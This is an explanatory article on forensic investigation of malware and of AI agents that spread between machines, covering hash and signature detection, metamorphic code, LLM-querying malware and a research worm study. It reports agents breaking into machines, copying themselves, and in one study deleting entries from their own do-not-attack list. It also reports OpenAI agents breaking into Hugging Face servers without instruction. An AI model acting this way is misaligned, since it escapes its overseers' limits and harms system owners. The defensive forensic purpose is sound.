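# Forensic analysis of AI agents that work out how to spread at runtime

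## How malware is investigated, and what an improvising AI agent changes

Malware is software written to damage, spy on or take over computers without their owners' consent. Malware forensics investigates what such a program did in an attack, how it spread between machines and who was behind it. An investigator usually starts from a captured copy of the program, assuming that its author coded everything it could do before it ran.

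That assumption weakens when the intruder is an AI agent, which is a language model run in a loop with tools so that it chooses and carries out its own next steps. An agent can work out during a run how to get into another machine or survive a restart, and the commands it uses may not have been in any file an investigator could have captured beforehand. Forensic work on agents therefore relies less on the program and more on records of the run. The field is young, and Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, present what is to their knowledge the first forensic study of a personal AI assistant, the open-source OpenClaw.

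### Reading a captured program

The quickest test of a suspect file is its hash, a short number that a mathematical function computes from every byte of the file. Identical files have identical hashes, so an investigator can look up the hash in a list of known malware. Any change to the file produces a different hash. For example, the function HAVAL turns the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" into a 64-digit hexadecimal number that begins b89c551c. Changing "dog" to "cog" produces a number that begins 60983bb8, and comparing the two numbers doesn't reveal that the sentences differ by only one letter.

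A byte signature is more forgiving, because it looks for one characteristic sequence and ignores the rest of the file. Many analysts write signatures for YARA, a pattern-matching tool whose documentation gives the example `E2 34 ?? C8 A? FB`. Each pair of characters stands for one byte, and a question mark matches anything. Suppose that a program contains such a sequence and that its author alters a single byte:

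| Bytes in the file | Hash of the whole file | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| `E2 34 07 C8 A1 FB` (original) | known | matches |
| `E2 34 09 C8 A1 FB` | new | matches |
| `E3 34 07 C8 A1 FB` | new | fails |

A good signature uses bytes that the program cannot easily do without and puts wildcards where the author is likely to make changes. YARA also allows gaps of variable length, so a signature can still match after a few bytes are inserted.

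Hashes and signatures identify a program that somebody has seen before. To learn where an unfamiliar program came from, analysts look for other static artifacts, which they can read from the file without running it. *Survey of Machine Learning Techniques for Malware Analysis* (2017) lists the programming language, embedded internet addresses, and the human language of comments. Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, leave traces of their version and settings. Blocks of code that also occur in older malware can link a new program to a known group.

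Analysts combine such clues. In December 2020 the security company FireEye discovered that attackers had hidden malware in updates to Orion, a product of the IT management company SolarWinds. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Advanced Persistent Threat Attribution* (2024), investigators attributed the campaign to APT29, a group backed by Russia, because the code resembled the group's earlier malware and because the attackers chose victims and stayed quiet inside the networks for months, as the group usually did. The survey rates each kind of clue by how hard it is to manipulate. Hashes and addresses score low because an attacker can easily change them. Code and working methods score high, on the grounds that an attacker can hardly fake them without hampering the attack. These ratings are expert judgments on a three-point scale, and the rating for code seems too high given the case of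 Olympic Destroyer, described below.

### Recognising an author by style

Programmers have habits in how they declare variables or handle files. Caliskan, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2015), in *When Coding Style Survives Compilation*, tested whether those habits remain recognisable after a compiler has discarded variable names and rearranged the program's structure. They used programs from Google Code Jam, an annual contest in which everyone solves the same tasks, so that a classifier could not identify programmers by what their programs do.

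The main experiment used nine C++ programs from each of 100 programmers, all compiled with the same settings. The researchers used software to turn each compiled file back into machine instructions (disassembly) and then into an approximation of source code (decompilation). From both, they extracted about 705,000 features, such as short runs of instructions and elements of the code's grammatical structure. They kept the 53 that best separated one author from another without duplicating each other. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of 500 decision trees, on eight programs per author and tested it on the ninth, which always solved a task absent from the training set. It identified the author correctly 96% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing. Accuracy was 83% with 600 programmers, and 65% with 100 programmers and only one training program from each.

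*Does Coding Style Really Survive Compilation?* (Ali, Bilgis and colleagues, 2025), a later replication, reported much lower accuracy, about 63% for 100 programmers. It used the original code and the same tools, but the owners of the original dataset had withheld it for privacy reasons, so the team built a similar one from the same contest. The choice of programmers and tasks may explain part of the difference.

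Even 63% is probably too high. One of the disassemblers treats the whole file as instructions, including tables of names and numerical constants. Caliskan and colleagues knew this but thought it might not harm a statistical classifier. In the replication, the misread data helped the classifier and made up 29 of the 33 top features from this disassembler. When Ali and colleagues restricted the disassembler to real code, accuracy among 20 authors fell from 82% to 68%. Some compilers also embed the source file's name in the finished program, so if a programmer has named the file after himself, the classifier can identify him from that name.

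Programmers can still be recognized at rates well above chance, but under conditions that malware investigators seldom have. The main experiments assume a closed list of candidates with known samples from each, a known compiler and a single author per program.

Language models write code in recognisable styles. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) describes a classifier that identified, with 95.4% accuracy, which of five models had written a C program. If a model wrote the malicious code, its style may lead an investigator to the model but not to the person who asked for the code, because many people can use the same model.

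### A planted trace

In February 2018, malware struck the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* (2018) reports that it temporarily paralysed IT systems ahead of the opening ceremony and shut down display monitors. Analysts named it Olympic Destroyer and soon found code in it that resembled the work of several known groups. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018), published on 14 February, concluded that the overlaps offered many leads but no firm attribution, and that someone might have planted them to confuse researchers.

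The most tempting lead pointed to Lazarus, a group that investigators had tied to North Korea. The component that erased files worked much like a Lazarus eraser and had the same "Rich header". Microsoft's linker, which combines the compiled pieces of a program, writes this header into the file to record which tools made the pieces and how many each tool made. Two files with the same Rich header would normally come from the same developers.

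Kaspersky's analysts reported on Securelist, the company's research site, that the header did not match the rest of the file. The header listed parts made with Visual Studio 6, a Microsoft toolset from the 1990s. But the file referred to a system library that did not exist when that toolset came out, and it began with a start-up routine that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. When the analysts built an almost identical program with the 2010 toolset, they got a completely different header. Somebody had copied the file's header from a Lazarus sample. The analysts also found a variant whose timestamp placed it shortly after the attack on the Games' hotels. Its header looked genuine, apparently because the attackers had been in a hurry and forgotten to forge it.

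Axios' *Olympic Destroyer malware a false flag operation* (2018) reported another mismatch. The malware in the North Korean attacks was protected by passwords of more than 30 characters, while Olympic Destroyer used "123". The references in CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)* show that the British government publicly blamed Russia in October 2020.

The attackers could copy the header with little effort because nothing in the program depends on it, but to make it agree with the start-up code and the libraries, they would have had to build the program with the old tools. The same reasoning applies to an agent's records. An entry that the agent could have altered is most useful as evidence when it agrees with something that the agent could not alter.

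### The parts of an agent

Ordinary malware contains its instructions in its file. An AI agent uses a model made up of weights, a file of learned numbers in which an analyst cannot find a passage that means "connect to this machine". The model runs within a harness, ordinary software that feeds it context, runs its tool calls and stores its memory. A tool call is a structured request by the model for the harness to do something, such as run a command.

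On each turn of the loop, the harness sends the model the instructions, any stored memory and the results so far. The model may write out some reasoning, called its chain of thought, and then issues a tool call. The harness carries out the call and adds the result to the context, which it sends back to the model on the next turn. The transcript of a run contains the instructions, the tool calls and their results, and the reasoning if the harness keeps it.

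Gruber and Hilgert found that the transcripts were the richest single source of evidence in OpenClaw. The transcripts record each tool call with its arguments and an identifier, and the result has the same identifier, so an investigator can match a command to its outcome. The record of the model's reasoning is less complete, because OpenClaw stores whatever the model's provider sends back, and for some leading commercial models that is a summary rather than the full text.

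The two researchers also got different traces when they repeated identical actions under fixed conditions, a difficulty that malware analysts seldom face on this scale. When they asked for a reminder, OpenClaw might create a scheduled job or edit a text file of tasks that it consults periodically. Configuration files and directory layouts stayed the same from run to run, but the agent's reasoning, choice of tools and notes to its own memory varied. This behaviour is runtime-generated, meaning that the model chooses the steps during the run and nobody wrote them into a program beforehand. A signature drawn from one run may therefore match nothing in the next.

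### What it means for an agent to spread

A classic computer worm copies itself to a new machine and takes control of it in one step, so "spread" needs no further definition. For AI agents, "spread" can mean three different events, and an investigator who confuses them will search in the wrong place.

An agent may copy itself to another machine by moving the harness, the instructions and either the weights or some means of reaching them. This leaves files and a running process on the new machine. An agent may also take control of more machines while it keeps running where it started. Searching those machines for a copy of the agent would find nothing, and the evidence is in host and network logs, which machines and networks record independently of the agent's transcript. Finally, an agent may pass its methods to other agents, which doesn't require moving a program or compromising another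 machine. The evidence is then a message, or suddenly similar commands from agents that should have had no contact. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that shared methods on a message board and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told how.

Persistence means keeping or regaining access after a restart, a clean-up or the end of a run. An agent can persist on a single machine without spreading in any sense.

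### From fixed code to improvised steps

How far captured code takes an investigator depends on how much of the behaviour its author settled in advance.

The easiest malware to investigate is a fixed program, which carries the same instructions in every copy. A hash identifies it, and a signature can catch its close variants. An analyst can take it apart to learn how it enters a machine, what it does there and which addresses it contacts, and may find clues to its author. Even then, the code shows only where the program could go, so the analyst needs logs to find out which machines it reached.

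Metamorphic malware rewrites its own code in each copy while keeping its function. A hash therefore identifies only one copy, and simple byte signatures often fail. But the function is still in the file, so an analyst who studies one copy closely can learn what the others do. Clues to the author become less reliable because the rewriting may obscure the author's coding style.

When a program asks a model for code as it runs, its file contains only part of its logic. SentinelLABS's *Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys* explains that signatures for the malicious logic fail because it arrives during the run and can differ each time, but that the program still has to carry its prompts and a way to reach the model, such as an access key. From these an analyst can often tell what the program's author wanted and which model service it used, but has to find the exact commands elsewhere.

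An agent that plans its own steps gives an investigator the least to read in advance. Its harness may be a popular package that thousands of people run for harmless purposes, in which case the hash identifies the package but reveals nothing about the intrusion. The instructions may not mention an attack. The harness and its configuration do show the limits on what the agent could do at the start: which model it called, which tools it had and what permissions came with them. Only the records of the run show how the agent moved from one machine to the next.

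Incidents can mix these cases. An agent may write a small fixed program and leave it on a machine. Investigators can examine that program with hashes, signatures and disassembly as usual, but these methods won't show why the agent wrote it.

### Five questions for the investigator

A single file helps investigators answer nearly every question about a fixed program, but they need different evidence for different questions about an agent.

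The investigator first has to establish which model ran and what instructions, tools and memory contents it had. These all shape what an agent does, and the instructions, tools and memory may have changed since the incident. The investigator then traces where the agent went, keeping the three meanings of spread separate and checking each machine's logs for access that continued after the run ended.

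Both answers depend on records, so the investigator must check whether those records are true. An agent with enough access to a machine may be able to alter the transcript stored on it. The investigator therefore needs corroboration, which means confirming a transcript entry with a record that the agent could not have written.

Investigators have more trouble determining why an agent took an action than why ordinary malware did, because an analyst can usually infer the purpose of a malware routine from its effect. An agent might run the same command because a user explicitly ordered it, because the agent interpreted a vague order loosely, or without any prompting. Gruber and Hilgert classify actions along these lines and add a category for actions whose origin can't be determined. They add that the chain of thought alone can't establish the origin, since it often omits cues that shaped the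 model's answer.

The last question is who is responsible. The SolarWinds investigators were looking for the people who wrote and deployed the malware. With an AI agent, a company may have trained the model, a developer may have built the harness and an operator may have started the run. Yet none of them may have written or foreseen the command used to break into the machine.

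## Metamorphic malware and what stays constant when an agent improvises

To answer these questions, an investigator has to recognise the same intruder on different machines by something that doesn't change from one to the next. Antivirus researchers have looked for such constants since virus writers began to vary their code. Metamorphic malware was one of their hardest cases, and an agent is harder still because it can change what it does as well as what its code looks like.

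### How a metamorphic engine rewrites code

*Analysis and Detection of Metamorphic Computer Viruses* (Wong, 2006) describes how virus writers arrived at metamorphism. They first encrypted the body of the virus with a different key in each copy, but every copy carried the same short decryption routine, which scanners could match with a signature. Polymorphic viruses varied the routine too. Scanners then ran suspect programs in an emulator, a simulated computer, until the decrypted body appeared in memory, where it was the same for every copy. A metamorphic virus has no constant body to find, because a component called the metamorphic engine rewrites its instructions in each new copy.

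Some malware carries a morphing engine and rewrites itself as it spreads, as in Sridhara's *Metamorphic Worm That Carries Its Own Morphing Engine* (2012). Other engines are construction kits, which produce many variants of a virus in advance.

Either way, the engine exploits the fact that many different instruction sequences have the same effect. Take a harmless program that puts 0 into a register (a small storage slot in the processor), adds 5 and prints the result. Here are three copies of it:

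| Copy A | Copy B | Copy C |
|---|---|---|
| `set r1, 0` | `subtract r2, r2` | `jump to next line` |
| `add r1, 5` | `add r2, 0` | `xor r3, r3` |
| `print r1` | `add r2, 5` | `add r3, 5` |
| | `print r2` | `do nothing` |
| | | `print r3` |

All three copies print 5. Copy B uses a different register, gets its zero by subtracting the register from itself, and then adds 0, which has no effect. Copy C gets its zero from XOR, which yields 0 whenever its two inputs are equal, and includes two lines of junk. A signature with a wildcard for the register would still match the last two lines of A and B, but not C, where junk separates those lines.

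An engine can also reorder the code. It can swap two neighbouring instructions if neither changes a register that the other uses. The virus W32/Ghost shuffled its ten subroutines, which have 3,628,800 possible orders. Scanners could still find it with search strings because each subroutine stayed intact.

### Reducing the copies to one form

Normalisation reverses the engine's work. An analyst writes rules that replace every known variation with a single standard version, and applies them to each copy before comparing anything. Three rules are enough for the toy program:

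1. Delete lines that have no effect, such as adding 0 or jumping to the next line.
2. Replace every way of producing a zero with `set`.
3. Number the registers in the order in which they appear.

In copy B, the first rule removes `add r2, 0`, the second turns `subtract r2, r2` into `set r2, 0`, and the third renames `r2` as `r1`, which produces copy A. Copy C reduces to the same three lines, so a hash of the normal form identifies all three copies, although their original hashes differ.

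Real programs are harder to normalise. On common processors, a subtraction also sets flags, which are status bits that a later instruction may test, while loading a zero leaves them unchanged. The two are interchangeable only if no instruction reads the flags before another overwrites them. The normaliser has to confirm this for every replacement and also work out which parts of the program can never run. If an engine uses a transformation that the analyst hasn't foreseen, its copies won't reduce to the expected form.

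### Counting instructions

A second approach looks for statistical regularities across the differing copies. In *Hunting for Metamorphic Engines*, Stamp and Wong (2006) trained hidden Markov models on viruses from NGVCK, a construction kit whose makers advertised almost completely variable code.

A hidden Markov model describes a sequence of visible items that depend on states nobody can observe. Wong gives the example of a researcher who wants to know which past years were hot and which were cold, but has only the rings of an old tree. A hot year follows a hot year with probability 0.7, and a cold year follows a cold one with probability 0.6. The probability of a large ring is 0.5 in a hot year and 0.1 in a cold year. With a full set of such probabilities, the researcher can calculate how likely any series of rings is by adding up the probability that it occurs together with each possible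 series of hot and cold years. For the rings small, medium, small, large, there are 16 possible series of years, and the total is about 0.0096.

In the virus model, the names of the instructions replace the rings. Training adjusts the probabilities to make the known members of the family as likely as possible. A new program's score is then based on the logarithm of its probability, divided by the number of instructions so that a long program doesn't score badly just for being long. Nobody assigns meanings to the hidden states in advance. After training, most instructions belonged to only one state, and Stamp and Wong said they were not sure what this meant.

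The experiment used 200 NGVCK viruses, 40 ordinary programs and 25 viruses from other kits. The models distinguished the NGVCK viruses from all the ordinary programs, though viruses from one other kit scored close to the NGVCK family. With a suitable threshold, 17 of the 25 models detected every NGVCK virus in their tests, and 10 raised no false alarms. Three commercial scanners detected none of the ten NGVCK viruses they were given among other samples.

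A much simpler method did even better. Stamp and Wong compared two programs by looking for groups of three consecutive instructions that occurred in both, in any order. They kept only the longer runs of matches and calculated what share of each program these runs covered. By this measure, NGVCK viruses were only about 10% similar to one another on average, compared with 35% for ordinary programs and 60% or more for viruses from the other kits. But the kit had varied its viruses so thoroughly that they had almost nothing in common with ordinary programs. Only eight of 400 comparisons scored above zero, and the highest score was 1.2%. Comparing a suspect file with any single NGVCK virus was therefore enough, and this test classified all 105 programs correctly.

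The perfect score is weak evidence of how well the methods would work on other engines. All the ordinary programs came from Cygwin, a collection of Unix tools for Windows, so they may have resembled each other more than software in general does. Stamp and Wong also pointed out that an engine could escape both methods if its copies differed from each other and resembled ordinary programs. Researchers later built an engine to defeat hidden Markov models, and the existing detectors missed its copies.

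Chouchane, Walenstein and Lakhotia (2008), in *Metamorphic authorship recognition using Markov models*, treated the metamorphic engine as an author. An engine has a limited set of transformations, and patterns in how it applies them may show in the code, much as a programmer's habits do.

### Watching what the program does

If rewriting the code doesn't change its function, an analyst can ignore the code and record what the program does when it runs, such as which files it opens and which machines it contacts. Copies A, B and C, for example, all print 5 however much junk code they contain.

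Some features stay constant because the virus needs them to work. Many viruses mark the files they infect so that they don't infect them again. Virus Bulletin (2006) gives the example of Bistro.B, which leaves the hexadecimal value 51 in a header field meant for the linker's version number. A scanner can look for the same mark. The mark alone is weak evidence, since a harmless file might contain the same value, but without it the virus couldn't detect which files it had already infected.

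### The limits of perfect detection

In the 1980s, Fred Cohen proved that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program and every machine, whether the program is a virus. He defined a virus as a sequence of symbols that causes the machine processing it to write another virus, possibly an altered copy, somewhere else. Spinellis (2003), in *Reliable Identification of Bounded-Length Viruses is NP-Complete*, notes that Cohen's reasoning is similar to the proof that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops.

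In a simple version of the argument, for any program P, one can write a second program that simulates P and copies itself if and only if P stops. A perfect virus detector could tell whether the second program replicates, and therefore whether P stops. No algorithm can do that for every P, so no perfect detector exists.

Spinellis asked an easier question, closer to what a scanner does. Given a known virus of bounded length, is a particular file one of its mutations? This problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is quick to check and that a fast method for solving the problem would also give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody knows a fast method for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

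The proof uses satisfiability, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Spinellis imagines a virus that carries a formula, a counter and a flag. In each generation the virus reads the binary digits of the counter as truth values, tries them in the formula and sets the flag to "true" if the formula comes out true. It then adds 1 to the counter. Once the flag is true, it stays true. For the formula "(x₀ or x₁) and not x₀", the virus goes through these steps:

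| Counter | x₁ | x₀ | Formula | Flag afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | false | false | false |
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | true | true | false | true |

The next copy has the counter at 4 and the flag at "true". Such a copy can descend from the original only if some line of the table makes the formula true, so a detector that reliably recognises it as a mutation has also determined whether the formula is satisfiable. With 100 variables, the table would have more than 10³⁰ lines, and a fast, reliable detector would have to determine this without working through them.

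Both results concern detectors that must never be wrong. Spinellis points out that a scanner could mark every file that contains the virus's replication function, regardless of the values of the counter and flag. Its running time would grow linearly with file size. It would wrongly mark some combinations that the virus could never produce, but such files rarely turn up on real computers. An investigator faces an even looser requirement, because a forensic report can call a match probable or leave the question open.

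### Where the comparison with agents fails

All of these methods assume that the copies do the same thing. An engine's rewriting rules preserve the function of the code, and normalisation works by reversing those rules. An agent has no such rules to reverse. It might enter one machine with a password it has found and the next through a flaw in an unpatched program. The two sets of commands do different things and leave different traces, so no sequence of function-preserving substitutions can turn the first into the second.

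An investigator could describe both intrusions more abstractly, for example as "looked for a weakness, gained access, obtained administrator rights", but that description would also fit most other intruders. A description detailed enough to identify an agent may not match what it does next.

The better constants are the things an agent needs to choose any steps at all: weights, a harness, instructions and computing power, or a connection to a machine that supplies them. The agent always needs these, but it might switch to a different model, harness or computer, or receive new instructions, halfway through an intrusion. The investigator has to establish from the evidence that it did not.

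### Malware that queries a model

Programs that request code from a model while running fall between the two cases, because they must still contain their prompts and a way to reach the model.

PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program that Google discovered in June 2025, comes closest to a classic metamorphic engine. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a version that prompted Google's Gemini model every hour to rewrite the program's entire source code. The malware author's prompt required each new version to keep the decoy installer, the key for access to Gemini, and the instructions for the next rewrite, so an analyst could search for any of these. Another version stored Gemini's replies in a log file on the infected machine, where an investigator might have recovered the generated code.

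PROMPTFLUX also tried to copy itself to removable drives and shared network folders. But its author had disabled the self-rewriting function in the version with the log, and Google judged that the malware could not yet compromise a network or device. PROMPTFLUX shows what a malware author would have to preserve across rewrites, but not that the rewriting would work.

In 2025, the Russian group APT28 used a simpler program, PROMPTSTEAL (also known as LameHug), against Ukraine. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that this was the first malware it had seen query a language model in live operations. The program asked an open-weight model hosted by Hugging Face for commands to collect system information and documents, then ran whatever the model returned. The prompts stated in plain English what the attackers wanted.

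SentinelLABS found 284 different Hugging Face access keys across the samples of this program. All came from a collection of credentials that had leaked by 2023, so the keys led to the people who had lost them rather than to the attackers. The attackers probably included so many to keep the malware working after Hugging Face blocked some of them.

Keys are also too common to be evidence of malice. SentinelLABS searched a year of uploads to VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files, and found more than 7,000 files with keys for model services. Almost all were harmless, and many probably contained a key because a developer had been careless. Searching for prompts worked better. The researchers extracted them from the files, used a language model to rate how malicious each one looked, and then read the top-rated ones themselves.

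The address of the model service can help date a program. MalTerminal, which SentinelLABS found, contained an address that OpenAI phased out in November 2023, so it was probably written before then. That would make it the earliest known malware of this kind.

A program that uses an open-weight model doesn't need a commercial API key. One example is PromptLock, which the security company ESET discovered in 2025. ESET had not seen it in real attacks, and it turned out to be a university's research project. PromptLock called OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b through Ollama, a program for running models on one's own hardware, and executed the scripts that the model wrote. Its file still contained the prompts, including a long list of programming mistakes for the model to avoid. SentinelLABS took the list as a sign that the developers had struggled with faulty output, so such a list may tell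 an investigator something about how the developers worked.

QUIETVAULT, a program that steals passwords and other credentials, carried even less. It searched for further secrets using AI tools that its victims had already installed on their machines. The harness and the model access therefore belong to the victim, and of the items discussed here, only the prompt comes from the attacker. Google Threat Intelligence Group lists QUIETVAULT among the malware observed in operations.

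### A worm that plans its own attacks

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that carries its own harness and can run its model on the machines it breaks into. The team, led from the University of Toronto, released the agent on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. They had planted at least one known type of weakness in every machine. The agent used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025, small enough to run on a single graphics processor (GPU) with 80 gigabytes of memory.

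The researchers ran the experiment 15 times for seven days each, without human intervention. On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained administrator rights on 23.1 machines and launched copies of itself on 20.4. Each copy launched by another copy counted as a new generation, and the worm reached 5.1 generations on average, with a maximum of seven in two runs.

Guan and colleagues mistakenly state that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network. It exploited 23.1 of the 33 machines, which is 70.0%. Dividing 23.1 by the 31.3 vulnerabilities gives 73.8%. Their figure of 61.8% for the machines with copies is correct. They also report that 44% of all break-in attempts succeeded, but the 346 successes are only 36% of all 954 attempts. They are 44% of the 785 attempts in which the worm had found the right vulnerability.

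The worm controlled an average of 23.1 machines per run but had copies on 20.4 of them, so a search for copies alone would have missed nearly three.

The worm had no fixed list of attacks. It examined each machine, guessed at its weakness and wrote commands to exploit it. When an attempt failed, it or another copy could try something else. Three of the machines had vulnerabilities that became public only in 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm read published information about them during the run and succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts. An investigator therefore can't rule out a model just because the attack used a flaw newer than its training data, and needs to know which documents the agent could consult.

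### What stayed the same in the Toronto worm

The worm improvised much less when copying itself than when breaking in. The model kept making syntax errors when it had to set up its own software on a new machine, so the researchers gave it ready-made tools for packaging the code, installing what it needed and starting the copy. With these tools, 88% of the successful break-ins led to a working copy, though the model still had to solve problems when an installation failed. An investigator who had captured the harness could have learned from it how the worm normally copied itself, but not how it had broken in.

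But the harness didn't always stay the same, because on several occasions the worm rewrote parts of its own code. For example, the researchers had included a list of addresses that it must not attack, and it sometimes removed an address from the list before choosing that machine as a target. The worm didn't escape the test network, whose barriers were outside the virtual machines, where it couldn't reach them. After the worm rewrites its code, two copies of the harness may have different hashes even though one descends from the other.

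The worm could have changed the part of its code that wrote the logs, so Guan and colleagues also checked the machines directly. After each run, a separate program logged into every machine and looked for running copies of the worm, traces of earlier copies and access with administrator rights. The reported results combine the logs with these checks, which makes the figures for the spread more trustworthy than figures from the logs alone.

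The evidence that the worm could run on stolen computing power is weaker. In the 15 runs, a shared pool of 30 GPUs outside the test network ran the model, and the copies sent their requests back to it through the chain of machines along which the worm had spread. The researchers separately tested whether the worm could set up its model on a machine with a GPU, giving it administrator access from the start. It succeeded in 68.8% of 32 attempts, compared with 93.8% for ordinary copying without a local model.

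The worm made hundreds of calls to the model for each target and took about five days to reach half the network. A worm like this can't easily avoid running a model, which requires either heavy GPU use on the infected machine or repeated traffic to another machine that has a GPU. The GPU use would show up in the infected machine's performance records and the traffic in network logs, if anyone keeps them.

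The worm also regularly made connections on unusual ports, added login keys to the machines it controlled and tried the same passwords on many machines. Guan and colleagues suggest that defenders could watch for these patterns, but warn that they come from a prototype and other AI worms might not share them.

That warning matters because the researchers deliberately gave the worm no instructions or tools for hiding its traces. The network also had no antivirus software or active defences. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore describes the experiment as stronger evidence for autonomous adaptation than for covert operation. The experiment can't show how many of these traces would remain if an agent tried to remove them, or how the worm would fare on a network where most machines are secure.

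The researchers also designed the worm to spread. Three of the eight phases in its harness dealt with copying, so the results concern what an agent can do when directed to replicate, and don't show that a model would do so unprompted. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan and colleagues at Fudan University studied copying without the break-ins. Guan and colleagues group this work with other tests of whether agents can obtain computing power, copy their code or weights and start a new instance. Success in such a test shows that an agent can copy itself, but not that it can get into a machine without the owner's permission.

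### The constants and their substitutes

An agent that gives up one constant often depends on another instead. If it leaves its weights behind, it needs a connection to a machine that has them. If it avoids commercial services, it doesn't need a key, but the model has to run on somebody's GPU. An investigator who finds one item missing can therefore look for its substitute. The table lists what each constant can identify and how an agent could manage without it. Identifying the model from its behaviour is a separate problem of attribution.

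| Constant | What it can identify | How an agent could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model, but not the person who ran it | Query a model on another machine, or switch to a different model |
| Harness | The software package and, if somebody has customised it, perhaps the developer | Use an AI tool already installed on the victim's machine, as QUIETVAULT did. The Toronto worm kept its harness but sometimes altered it |
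| Instructions and prompts | What the operator wanted, sometimes in the operator's own words | Receive new instructions from elsewhere during the run |
| Access key | An account with a model service, whose owner may be a victim of theft | Use an open-weight model on its own or stolen hardware |
| Computing power | The machine on which the model ran | Use a commercial service or another compromised machine |
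| Connection to a model | Which machines relied on a model elsewhere | Run the model on the same machine |
| Ready-made tools | Machines on which copies arrived in the same way | Write new commands for each machine, probably with more failures |

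## Preserving the evidence an agent leaves

Investigators can recognise an agent by its harness, prompts or access keys only if somebody has saved them, and some of this evidence disappears within minutes of a run ending. They therefore collect the shortest-lived evidence first, a rule they call the order of volatility. Delay does more harm than it does with ordinary malware, because no captured program can replace the lost records.

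### What to secure first

The shortest-lived evidence is in the machine's running memory. OpenClaw, for example, doesn't save the context it assembles for each call to the model. Satter, Salmon and colleagues (2026) built a program, MCPRecon, that recovers an agent's exchanges with its tools from a copy of memory. It searches for messages in the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting models to tools. Each request has an identifier that the reply repeats, so MCPRecon can match a tool call to its result even if no log exists. But computers constantly reuse memory, so the investigator has to make the copy soon.

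Switching the machine off would stop the agent but erase the machine's memory. Cutting the network connection is often better. An agent that depends on a hosted model then can't choose any more steps, although its harness may still run clean-up code. If the model runs on the same machine, the agent can keep working and might delete files, so the investigator needs to pause the whole machine. Taking a snapshot of a virtual machine pauses it and saves its memory and disk at the same moment.

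A container is an isolated environment that software can create for one task and delete afterwards. OpenClaw can run commands in a container, and deleting the container also deletes any files the agent wrote only there.

OpenClaw writes its runtime logs to a temporary directory and deletes those older than 24 hours when it starts, so an investigator who restarts it to see how it behaves may destroy logs. OpenClaw also keeps a list of subagents, which are helpers that an agent starts for part of a task. It can remove a subagent from the list as soon as the subagent finishes, or by default 60 minutes after the subagent started.

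Records at the company that hosts the model may include reasoning that never reached the user's machine. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements to store nothing unless the law required it. *When the AI lies to its own logs* (Fortuna, 2026) estimates that in many deployments the relevant data expires after seven to 30 days, but gives no source. An investigator can't copy these records without the company's help, so the investigator should ask the company on the first day to preserve them.

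| Evidence | When it disappears | Who holds it if a company hosts the model | Who holds it if the model runs on a seized machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running memory and context | When the program ends or the power goes off | The agent's machine has the harness's part, the company the model's part | The seized machine, partly in its GPU |
| Containers | Often at the end of a task | The agent's machine or a cloud company | Usually the seized machine |
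| Temporary logs | After about a day in OpenClaw | The agent's machine | The seized machine |
| Provider-side records | After some weeks, if the company stores them at all | The model company | Nobody, because none exist |
| Session files, scheduled tasks, memory stores | When the agent or a user changes or deletes them | The agent's machine | The seized machine |
| Credentials | When somebody deletes them | The agent's machine, while the services that issued them have login records | The same |
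| Weights | Rarely, though a company may retire a model | The model company | The seized machine |

Repairs can destroy evidence too. In *When AI Agents Go Rogue, the Logs Become Evidence*, Losey (2026) recounts how OpenAI responded when its agents caused an outage on 4 July 2026, before they broke into Hugging Face. The company rebuilt the package server the agents had exploited, revoked credentials and cleared the agents' message board. Clearing such a board destroys the messages unless somebody copies them first.

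Credentials are worth recording before anyone revokes them, because they can connect incidents. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials during its clean-up and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked them because the intruder had used them, and the two companies realised they were investigating the same attack.

### When the model is on the seized machine

When a model runs locally, the investigator doesn't have to request evidence from a provider, but the evidence may be spread over several programs. *LangurTrace* (Jeong, Lee and Park, 2025) distinguishes the software that runs the model, the interface in which a person types, and packages that combine the two. The traces it identifies include chat records and uploaded files. The conversations may therefore be in a different folder from the software that runs the model.

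*Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) describes tests of three popular programs for running models locally, Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp, on Windows and Linux. The researchers compared disk images from before and after installation. They also copied the machine's memory while chatting with the models, because prompts and temporary settings may never reach the disk. Their tools copy ordinary memory, but a model running on a GPU keeps much of its working state in the GPU's own memory, which needs to be copied separately.

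### How Gruber and Hilgert mapped OpenClaw

To preserve an agent's files, an investigator has to know where they are. Gruber and Hilgert read OpenClaw's source code to see where it might store data. They then installed it on a virtual machine running Debian Linux and carried out one action at a time, such as sending a voice message, adding a calendar event or starting a subagent. After each action, they saved a complete copy of the disk.

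Software compared each image with the one before and listed every file that had appeared, disappeared or changed its name, content or timestamps. A sound file that first appears in the image made after a voice message probably came from that message. Operating systems also change files on their own, so the researchers filtered out those changes. They then opened the remaining files and compared the contents with what they had sent.

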